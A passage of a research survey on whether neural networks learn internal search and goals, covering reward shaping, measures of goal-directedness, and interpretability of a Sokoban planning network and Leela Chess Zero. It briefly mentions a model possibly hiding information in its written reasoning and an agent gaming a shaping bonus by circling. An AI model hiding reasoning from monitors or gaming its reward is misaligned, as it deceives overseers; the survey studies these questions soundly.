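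Rules in successive layers can also carry out some of the steps of a search. In the earlier chess example, the usual knight move loses the queen because a bishop stands one square over. One rule could give the knight move a high score. A rule in a later layer could lower that score when the knight shields the queen from the bishop, and a rule after that could raise the score of a move that drives the bishop away. The combined effect is to consider a move, check one of its consequences and replace it. With enough rules in the right order, a network could match a shallow search in the positions its rules cover.

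The limit on depth disappears when a model writes out intermediate steps, since each forward pass can build on the last. A 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can run up to 96,000 layers in sequence, and it can reuse a routine without learning it again. Millidge described such written reasoning in 2022 as a very basic kind of direct optimization. Assistants now often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the argument from architecture still applies to each pass but much less to the whole system. A hybrid like AlphaGo is therefore plausible, in which learned rules propose and judge steps while the text keeps track of the search. People could read much of such a search, although Millidge warns that a model might hide extra information in its wording.

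### How a collection of rules should behave

If a network relies on narrow rules, it should fail abruptly on problems the rules don't cover, even when those problems look no harder than the ones it solves. Llama-3.1-8B fails this way when asked which month comes a given number of months after another. It answers 82% of questions correctly when the gap is a year or less, and most of its errors occur when the answer falls in the next calendar year. On longer gaps, such as twenty months after October, it often computes the right sum, 30, and then names the wrong month. A program that subtracted 12 until it reached a valid month would convert 30 to June as easily as 14 to February. The model's addition is general enough to work across several subjects, but its conversion of sums to months behaves more like an incomplete set of rules.

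If this view is right, an engineer should also find no single part that redirects the whole network. Making a rule-based chess network play to lose would mean changing thousands of rules. In Llama3-8B, about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation are unique to that operation, so no simple switch converts its mechanism for addition into one for subtraction. Feucht and colleagues could push the model's internal sum towards a number of their choice and change the month it named, but they replaced a value within the calculation without changing the task. Shard theory makes a similar prediction about goals, that weakening one drive should change behaviour only where that drive is active, and researchers have tested this on a maze-solving network.

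Finally, if networks are collections of learned rules, skill should build up gradually as training adds rules, without the sudden jump that Wentworth thinks general-purpose search could bring. Nikankin and colleagues checked saved copies of the model Pythia-6.9B from training steps 23,000 to 143,000. The arithmetic neurons in the final model had accumulated steadily, and the researchers found no sign of a different method at any stage. But the earliest copy was already good at arithmetic, so they would have missed any earlier jump.

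## The view that "search" and "goal" may not name definite internal facts

Both views assume that a network either searches or doesn't, even if nobody can yet tell which. Some researchers doubt this, arguing that the word "search" covers too many procedures to be worth testing for, and that any behaviour fits so many goals that none is clearly the real one.

### Ten possible steps of a search

In *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), Rubi Hudson reported failing to define search precisely enough for people to look for it inside a network. Hudson compared three methods. Babble and prune generates options in batches and uses the best from each batch to guide the next. Gradient descent starts with one option and keeps adjusting it. Binary search starts with every option and discards half at each step.

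Suppose each method has to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024. Partway through, babble and prune might store twenty scored guesses, gradient descent would store a single guess, and binary search would store only the two ends of the remaining range. A probe that looks for a list of scored guesses would detect only babble and prune.

Hudson lists ten steps that a search might include, and admits there may be more:

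- generating new options
- eliminating options
- evaluating options, by giving each a score
- comparing options without scoring them
- modifying options
- merging several options into fewer
- splitting options into more
- rearranging options into new groups or a new order
- selecting some options for further work
- "thinking", which means keeping the same options but considering the input differently

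Some of these steps are equivalent to combinations of others. For example, merging two options has the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other, so even someone who saw every change might not know which procedure was running. The options can also be things other than actions. A system could work backwards from good outcomes, or look for the chokepoints of a maze.

A definition that allows for all this would describe search roughly as a process that generates some options, repeatedly uses them to produce new ones, and stops when it has chosen an action. Hudson concludes that this definition is useless as a guide to what to look for. The distinction between selection and control doesn't help much, because one can describe even a thermostat as searching over the options "up" and "down". A commenter on the post argued that every language model searches, since it scores all the tokens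 in its vocabulary and picks a likely one. Another replied that the relevant options are whole sets of probabilities, and a model can produce one set without comparing it with any others. The two commenters agreed about what the model computes, so they disagreed only about whether to call it search.

A narrower definition of search would be easier to test, but it could miss what a network actually does. Hudson expects networks to use a series of heuristics that only approximates a search, in which case both sides of the debate are describing collections of heuristics. Hudson therefore suggests looking for single steps, such as evaluating or modifying, which are easier to define. Researchers who found one step could look for the others near it, or watch during training as the steps combined into something more like a search.

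Hudson thinks that finding a step of search in a network would be strong evidence that it searches. That seems to overstate the case for some steps, since a network trained only to judge who is winning a chess game evaluates positions without choosing anything. Hudson also warns that most searches may have no consistent objective. This would be a more serious problem for retargeting, because a researcher could find a search but no goal to replace. But a researcher can still test for a replaceable target without first defining search, as in the earlier maze example.

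### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Goals raise a similar problem, and here there are theorems. In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* assigns a number to each move from one state to the next, and the best policy is the one that collects the most reward in total. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to change the rewards without changing the best policy. Give every state s any number you like, its *potential* Φ(s). Then, to the reward for moving from s to s′, add

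γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

Imagine a corridor with a start, a middle and an end. The first step earns 0 and the second earns 1. Let γ be 1, so that delay costs nothing, and give the middle a potential of 5 and both ends a potential of 0. The first step now earns 0 + 5 − 0 = 5, and the second earns 1 + 0 − 5 = −4. The total is still 1. Along any route, each potential that the agent picks up on entering a state disappears when it leaves. If the start also had a side exit worth 0.5, the agent would still prefer the corridor. (When γ is 1, the theorem requires that every run eventually reaches an end state with a potential of 0.)

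Someone who saw only the new rewards would predict exactly the same behaviour as someone who saw the old ones, but they would disagree about what the agent values. The first might think that it values being in the middle of the corridor and is averse to leaving, while the second would think that it cares only about the end.

In general, adding the potentials lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Other bonuses can change the best policy. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 at the goal. With a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, going one step forward and one step back gains 2 − 1 = 1, so the cyclist does better by going back and forth forever than by finishing.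 With potentials, the step back would cancel the bonus for the step forward. In a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, an agent learning to ride a bicycle similarly rode in circles around its starting point.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward leads to the same result in its intended use. For example, potentials are harmless to anyone who only wants to predict an optimal agent, because they leave the best policy unchanged in every environment.

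Other ambiguities do matter once the environment changes. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 10 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 5 and 5, so both pairs lead to the same choices. If the first outcome becomes nine times as likely as the second, the average of 10 and 0 rises to 9 while the average of 5 and 5 stays at 5, so the two pairs may lead to different choices. We also can't infer from behaviour the reward for events that can't happen. If every door is red, a complete record of what an agent does wouldn't show how much it would value a blue one.

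These results assume that the agent pursues its reward perfectly. Without that assumption, the problem is much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy p(R). A perfect planner that wants to win at chess plays the best moves. A perfectly perverse planner always does the worst thing by its own lights, so if it wants to lose at chess, it also plays the best moves. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

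(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The two agents behave alike in every environment, so watching them for longer doesn't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Two minus signs turn one explanation into the other, so the two are almost equally simple. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, or that it has no preferences and just acts that way. Each consists of a description of the behaviour and a line or two more. An account of a person that other people would accept must also include what the person wants and exactly how they fall short of getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this takes much more information. They conclude that people can judge what others want only because people share assumptions that they didn't learn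 from observation.

Inspecting a network provides more evidence than observing its behaviour alone. This settles part of the problem, although researchers can often fit more than one circuit to the same network. The minus signs matter little. A route planner that picks the shortest distance and one that picks the highest value of minus-distance differ only in the sign of the numbers they compare, so nobody needs to decide which one "really" has short routes as its goal. The absurd explanations, however, imply different machinery from the sensible ones. "It gets a reward for whatever it does" is a fair description of the book of chess moves, which stores a move for each position, but anyone who could read the program that looks ahead would see why it describes that program badly.

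### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system can have a goal without having any particular kind of machinery. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An opponent could trace the electrical energy through the machine (the physical stance), follow the instructions in its program (the design stance), or assume that the computer is rational, decide what information and goals it has, and work out its best move (the *intentional stance*). Against a good chess computer, only the intentional stance is practical, and Dennett says it makes no difference to the calculation whether people call the computer's goals desires or "Intentional whatnots". The choice of stance is pragmatic, so an opponent can treat the machine as a player while a repairman treats it as a physical object.

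Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, insists that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although people can detect it only by trying the intentional strategy, which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and seeing how well it predicts behaviour. Whether the strategy works is a matter of fact rather than taste, just as it is a fact that astrology doesn't predict people's lives. On Dennett's account, if the strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in great detail, the system is a believer in the fullest sense. The strategy works on people and most other mammals, on clams to some extent, on chess computers, and "more modestly" on thermostats.

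MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. By their definition, a decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function (a score for each outcome) to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising this utility function" predicts it well. The hypothesis has to allow for incompetence, so it gives each action a probability proportional to

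exp(β × expected utility of the action)

The number β stands for how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it nearly always takes the best action. For one decision with n options, the measure is

the highest value, over all β, of the average of log(probability given to the action taken) − log(1/n)

The measure scores how much better one can predict an agent's decision by assuming it pursues the goal than by guessing at random. For a series of decisions, the measure adds up the scores.

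Suppose a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. With the best β, the predicted probability is also 80%, so the average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. One that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, as would one that always ran away from it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because such consistent failure is no accident, and note that a minus sign can be added if a different convention is preferred.

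The measure doesn't always recover the goal an agent was optimising. In one experiment, agents crossed a small grid to reach a goal region, which the researchers widened from one square to as many as four. The agents' scores for the true goal fell as the region grew, because doing well by accident became easier. But when the researchers used an algorithm to search for the goal that best predicted each agent's behaviour, the scores stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so their behaviour looked like the pursuit of those squares alone.

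A theorem in the paper shows how a means to a goal can look like the goal itself. If the mouse's position at the last step is the only way its choices affect whether it gets the cheese, it must score at least as high for standing there as for getting the cheese.

The result also depends heavily on which goals the researcher chooses to test for. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions, so researchers would learn little by measuring a language model against the text it produces. If an agent is pursuing something that nobody tested for, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that the agent has none. The measure also covers only the situations in which people observe the agent, so the book of moves and the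 program that wrote it would get the same score on the 50,000 recorded chess positions.

### Does it depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their example is a mouse running towards some cheese. It might want that piece or any piece, to eat now or to keep for later. However precisely we describe its goal, we can always add another condition to get a rival goal, and the mouse's behaviour may fit both. A measurement therefore shows how well a chosen model fits the mouse's behaviour, and other people could reasonably choose other models.

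They also don't think that looking inside a system would settle the matter. Different systems could pursue cheese by different internal means, so a probe that works on one might fail on another. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without having any internal representation of cheese. They cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found that cells in mouse brains tracked progress through a task. They take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

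Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't directly encode goals, though they acknowledge that the classifiers may have been at fault. The result seems weak evidence that there was no goal to find, because someone could probably have identified each network's task by running it on examples of both and seeing which it sorted correctly.

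Rajcic and Søgaard's point about precision is harder to answer, but it supports a more modest conclusion than theirs. If a mouse might be after cheese or anything yellow, an experimenter can test this by offering it yellow soap. Experiments can't rule out every rival explanation, but each one can rule out some, and the results don't depend on who is watching. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions. Behavioural tests have a further weakness, because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to look inside the agent as well.

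### What would make a goal real

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) largely agrees with Dennett but thinks that talk of stances makes goals sound more optional than they are. He proposes a *unity condition*, which lets people explain behaviour by goals only if doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That rule already covers everything it does, so adding that it wants food explains nothing. Another animal might dig, chase or climb, depending on what it sees and smells, and the only thing these episodes share is that each would probably bring it food. "It wants food" captures a pattern that no list of triggers would. Bennett also allows for mistakes, since an animal may do something that fails to bring it food where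 it is but would succeed in a place that looks similar.

Bennett's condition concerns behaviour, but other philosophers have proposed tests for what is inside. They start from the difference between carrying information and representing something. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age without any system using them to keep track of it, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that an internal state represents something if four conditions hold together:

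- The state carries information about the thing.
- The system is able to exploit that information.
- Exploiting it allows the system to behave robustly towards the thing, even when conditions change a little.
- The state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about which inks the printer had. Someone who finds their way with it uses only the information about streets, so for them the map represents streets and not ink. If they could use the map only to mop up a spill, it would represent neither streets nor ink for them.

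Many philosophers also expect representations to be capable of error. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of showing it, so only the thermometer can misrepresent it.

Researchers can test a network for information by probing and for use by patching. To test for error, they can look for inputs that the network misreads and check whether its behaviour follows the misreading. Othello-GPT passed a similar test when its predictions changed to match edits to its internal representation of the board.

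These tests suit beliefs better than goals, and Yetman limits the account to states that are meant to match the world. With a goal, the world is meant to change to match the state. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the setting isn't mistaken, and the boiler comes on to warm the room. A comparable test for a goal would be whether an internal state specifies an outcome that hasn't happened yet, whether the rest of the system uses that state to bring the outcome about, and whether changing the state changes the outcome the system works towards. This is close to asking whether the system is retargetable.

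The table applies each criterion to a thermostat set to 20 degrees and to the earlier chess program, which looks four moves ahead and counts pieces.

| Criterion | Goal of the thermostat | Goal of the chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Searching with a stored objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | None, since it compares no options | A lead in pieces four moves from now |
| Predictable as a rational agent (Dennett) | A room at 20 degrees | Winning the game |
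| Better predicted by a goal than by chance (MacDermott and colleagues) | A room at 20 degrees, scoring up to 0.69 for each on-or-off decision | Whichever target someone tests, scoring up to 3.4 for a move with 30 legal options |
| Uniting otherwise unrelated behaviour (Bennett) | None, since one kind of input always triggers one response | Winning pieces, by many different kinds of move |
| An internal state that specifies an outcome and steers the system towards it | 20 degrees, held in the setting | A lead in pieces, held in the scoring rule |

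Some of these disagreements are only about how broadly to use the word "goal". Deciding that a thermostat has a goal wouldn't change anyone's predictions of its behaviour. But the internal test does identify a real difference between devices that behave alike. In many car engines, a lump of wax melts at around 90 degrees and opens a valve to let coolant through. From the intentional stance, we can say the valve wants to keep the engine at that temperature, much as the thermostat wants a warm room. Unlike the thermostat, though, the valve has no separate setting, because the wax senses the temperature and its melting point fixes the target.

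The disagreement about the chess program has practical consequences. Suppose an opponent offers it a free pawn, and taking the pawn allows a forced checkmate six moves later. If the opponent knows nothing of the program's limits and assumes it wants to win, they will expect it to refuse. Someone who has read its code will correctly expect it to take the pawn. Dennett can accept this, since the opponent could keep the intentional stance and revise what they think the program wants or knows. But they would know to do this only after seeing it blunder.

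## What networks that play games have been found to compute

Games are a good place to look for search in neural networks, because their rules are exact and people know how to write programs that search for good moves. Of the two networks that researchers have studied most closely, one solves box-pushing puzzles and the other plays chess. Nobody built a planning procedure into either one, but researchers have found activations in both that represent moves several turns ahead and help determine the next move.

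### A puzzle network that gains from waiting

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. The standard levels have four boxes on a floor of 8 by 8 squares.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network design called DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM), which learns Sokoban from rewards alone. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, and it loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. The version that later researchers analyzed has about 1.3 million weights. It runs the same three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. The argument that a fixed number of layers leaves little room for search is much weaker for DRC, because it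 can reuse a routine and continue a calculation over many moves.

The behaviour of a recurrent network that plays Sokoban suggests that it plans ahead. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, gave the network six extra rounds of computation on the opening position before letting it move. Its solve rate rose by 4.7%, and it improved most on levels with long solutions. On some levels, without the extra rounds, the network put its first box on a target about four steps too early and blocked the rest of the puzzle.

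The network also often walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more computation before it makes a push it can't undo. Its internal plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Another network, trained with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty per step, stood still for more of this time, which suggests that the delay mattered rather than the walking.

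### Reading the plan from activations

A large set of learned rules might also give better answers after more rounds of computation, so Bush, Chung and colleagues looked inside a DRC network they had trained (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They count a network as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

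Researchers trained linear probes on a network that plays a box-pushing game. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board alone. Across the board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, a short, blocked route formed first, and a longer one then replaced it.

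To test whether the routes affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one. Editing the agent's route made it take the long way and still solve the level in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer. Editing a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of trials. Random edits of similar size worked in about 30% of trials for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for a box's.

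So the network has plans, but as Taufeeque and colleagues pointed out in 2024, a system can have a plan without having compared it with others. Their probe predicted the directions of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but they found no sign that the network attached values to competing plans. Extra time also didn't help the network more on levels where the A* algorithm had to explore more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

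### How the weights build a plan

A year later, several of the same researchers studied the same network's weights and reached a different conclusion. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Taking the same number from every square gives a map of the board, called a *channel*, so the network has 96 channels. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all of them by hand and found that 59, which they call *path channels*, are maps of future movement. In a channel for pushes to the right, for example, a strong activation on a square means that the agent will push a box right when the box is on that square. Of the other 37, eight mark targets and other objects, eight hold the agent's next move, and 21 have a meaning the researchers couldn't work out, if they have one.

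The network updates its channels with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. In a corridor of five squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5, the agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network first activates the "right" channel at square 1 in response to the box, and at square 4 in response to the target. One *plan-extension kernel* then copies activation one square forwards, from 1 to 2, while another copies it one square backwards, from 4 to 3. After this single update, the channel is active at all four squares and represents the whole route.

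Other kernels let a route turn corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a route goes straight where it can. Targets and walls contribute negative numbers, which stop routes from continuing past them. These kernels encode part of the rules of Sokoban, namely where a box ends up after a push and which pushes are impossible.

The negative numbers also let the network abandon a route. Taufeeque and colleagues show this on a 20-by-20 level in which a route growing backwards from the target reaches a junction:

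1. At the junction, the route could go straight on or turn. The kernel for going straight is stronger, so it goes straight.
2. It meets a wall, turns a corner and continues until it reaches a dead end at another wall.
3. The wall produces a strong negative activation at the dead end. The plan-extension kernels copy negative numbers just as they copy positive ones, so this one spreads back along the route towards the junction.
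4. The "straight on" activation at the junction weakens, and the turn that had lost out becomes active. The route now grows that way and joins the one coming forwards from the box.

When the researchers forced the activations at the dead end to be positive, the network kept the bad route and extended it through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative activation. Making that activation positive prevented the fading in 85% of cases in channels for distant moves, but only 49% in channels for moves within about ten steps. The difference may arise because negative activations have other uses in the short-term channels.

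One of those uses is to choose between routes. Suppose a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes appear at first. At the box's square, the short-term "down" and "right" channels each subtract from the other, so the slightly stronger one soon shuts the other off. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. When they removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

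An ablation confirmed that the path channels matter most. It erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Group size explains only part of the difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

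They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move, and compared the results with edits based on the probes from 2024.

| What the researchers edited | How often the agent switched to a different move as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels holding the next move | 99% to nearly 100% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2% |
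| Probe for the agent | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores for the next-move channels are little evidence of planning, since those channels come just before the output. For boxes, the path channels outperform the probe only by about the margin of error. They outperform it by much more for the agent's own movement, where the probe had apparently relied partly on channels that were correlated with the plan but did not control it.

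The explanation also helped the researchers fix a failure. The network could solve the 20-by-20-square version of the level with the dead end, but not the 30-by-30 or 40-by-40 versions, because activation faded as a route grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2 let it solve the 40-by-40 version. A larger factor could leave it stuck on a bad route and make activations elsewhere change chaotically.

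The account doesn't yet explain what makes the network leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. But four more networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run.

### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this network settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The 2019 definition requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective.

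There is good evidence that the network searches. It generates partial routes, extends them, eliminates some and selects among the rest, which covers several of the steps on Hudson's list. In 2024 the researchers looked for a separate value attached to each plan. They now think the activations in the path channels serve as the values, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, both effects spread along the route, and the network selects the route with the stronger activations.

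The evidence for an explicitly represented objective is weaker. The earlier chess program keeps its scoring rule in one place, but nobody has found a separate scoring rule for routes in the Sokoban network. The same activations hold the plan and determine whether the network keeps it. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues for a 2026 conference, calls this "sort of a value function" and the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented".

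These learned values also differ from the reward used in training. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the path activations don't reflect a route's length. The network normally picks short routes because they finish growing first. The researchers showed this by putting two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes needed two more squares, the network kept the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter route needed two, it kept the shorter one.

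This is a small, harmless version of the red-door problem. "Take the short route" and "take the route that connects first" give the same result on ordinary levels, and separating them took an unusual internal state. Another part of the network may still represent the penalty for each step. The network has a second output that estimates future reward, which Taufeeque and colleagues suspect it computes by counting the active squares in the path channels.

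The search works for many arrangements of walls, boxes and targets, but it is not general-purpose in Wentworth's sense, because its kernels encode the movement of boxes in Sokoban. There is also little sign of an internal target that someone could replace. In 2024, the researchers trained a probe to identify which target the network would fill next, then edited the network's activations to change the probe's answer. The agent's move changed accordingly in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% when they counted the best of several attempts. The probe was not very accurate, so a replaceable target may exist in a form it missed.

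The winner-takes-all connections formed between about 10 and 19 million steps into training, within the first 1% of a 2-billion-step run, which fits Wentworth's expectation that search could appear abruptly. Bush and colleagues also found that networks began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when probes could decode their plans well. But these networks were learning only one game, so the findings can't show whether search would improve performance across many tasks at once.

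### AI agents given the same question

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI agents could reach the same conclusions about Sokoban by themselves. Chung also worked on the Bush study. Du and Chung gave a trained network to six agents running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked them whether the network formed internal plans and how these guided its behaviour. The agents could run experiments and publish papers for one another in a simulated research community called Station, but had no web access.

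Du and Chung divided the findings of the Bush study into 11 parts. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 75.8%. The agents were good at finding plans with probes, but weaker at explaining how the network built those plans and at changing its behaviour by editing those plans. They also missed that the routes grow from both ends.

The models may have seen the original study during training, but memory alone seems unlikely to explain the result, because two other research systems that used some of the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings. Station's result therefore gives some independent support to the claim that the network represents plans. It adds less to the case for search, which rests mainly on evidence about how the plans form.

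### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. It normally combines its network with a hand-written tree search, but the network can also choose a move in one forward pass. Without the search, the network is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is trained to predict which moves the full engine's search would favour, so any internal shortcut that approximates looking ahead would help.

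Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that treats each square of the board much as a language model treats a token. This let Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examine what the network stores at each square. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't, because these were less likely to be solvable by rules of thumb alone.

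In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should hold information about the rook move before the knight moves. The researchers made a small change to each position that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from Leela's run on the altered position into its run on the original, one square at a time.

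In the middle layers, the square where the follow-up move would land was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability) by 1.88 on average, which is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares not directly involved in the first move, the follow-up or the alteration, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

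Each attention head in the network moves information between squares of the board, and has a number for every pair of squares that sets how much information passes from one to the other. One head in layer 12 often moves information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the first move. Setting the number for that pair to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had much less effect.

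Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces, such as the knight's jump. When the follow-up was a knight move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the knight heads from carrying information out of the square where the knight would land, and they did the same for bishops and rooks. This lowered the log-odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, which suggests the network uses these heads to compute what the piece would do from its new square. A probe also identified the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights.

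Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions, though some puzzles showed almost no effect. They don't show that it compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues say they did not test. In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree but had to settle for something broader. The network might detect a possible checkmate and choose a move that prepares for it, or it might go through its possible first moves and work out what could follow each. The experiments can't distinguish these two methods.

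### Longer lines and alternative lines

Jenner also tried a few positions in which either of two first moves led to checkmate. Disrupting one of them left the network's estimate of its chances high, but disrupting both made the estimate fall sharply. One would expect this if the network took the better of two options, though the team never tested it in a full experiment.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line of play, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the square of one line's follow-up move often made the network more likely to choose the other line. So its choice seems to depend on the later consequences of more than one option, at least when there are two good ones.

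Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. A probe predicted the seventh move better than chance, but not well. The head that Jenner and colleagues had found in layer 12 carried information back from the fifth move as well as the third, so the network uses some of the same parts to look different distances ahead, as Wentworth's view predicts.

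That head is also quite specialised. It matters most when the opponent has just captured the piece that moved, and it responds more strongly when the line ends in checkmate. A different head is more active in positions without a checkmate. Cruz concludes that these experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. There is strong evidence that it represents later moves, but only limited evidence so far that it searches among them. The experiments also don't show that it could pursue another goal, such as collecting pawns.

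### Solutions that the network finds and then rejects

Leela doesn't always play the right move, even when look-ahead finds it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to see which move the network ranked highest after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output ranked another move higher. They call these *forgotten puzzles*.

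An intermediate layer might find the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. The square of the follow-up move was again unusually important, and the head in layer 12 again carried information back from it. In one puzzle, zeroing the single number for that connection reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final MLP must have displaced it.

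In 87.3% of these puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network rejects it for a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned to prefer safe play. They measured how each layer's choices affected factors such as king safety and threats against the player, and found that later layers increasingly favoured cautious moves.

Steering the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing its opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random changes to the activations helped much less. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the rejections, but the steering probably does more than remove an override, since the steered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no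 layer had solved before.

The preference for safety is useful in ordinary games, where giving away a queen is usually a mistake. The policy from layer 13 had a rating of 1670 in the researchers' tournament, while the full network's was 2268, so the last layer greatly improves play overall. The training objective did not require these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move an average weight of 93.1%. Such positions had probably never come up in training, so a preference that worked in ordinary games carried over to them.

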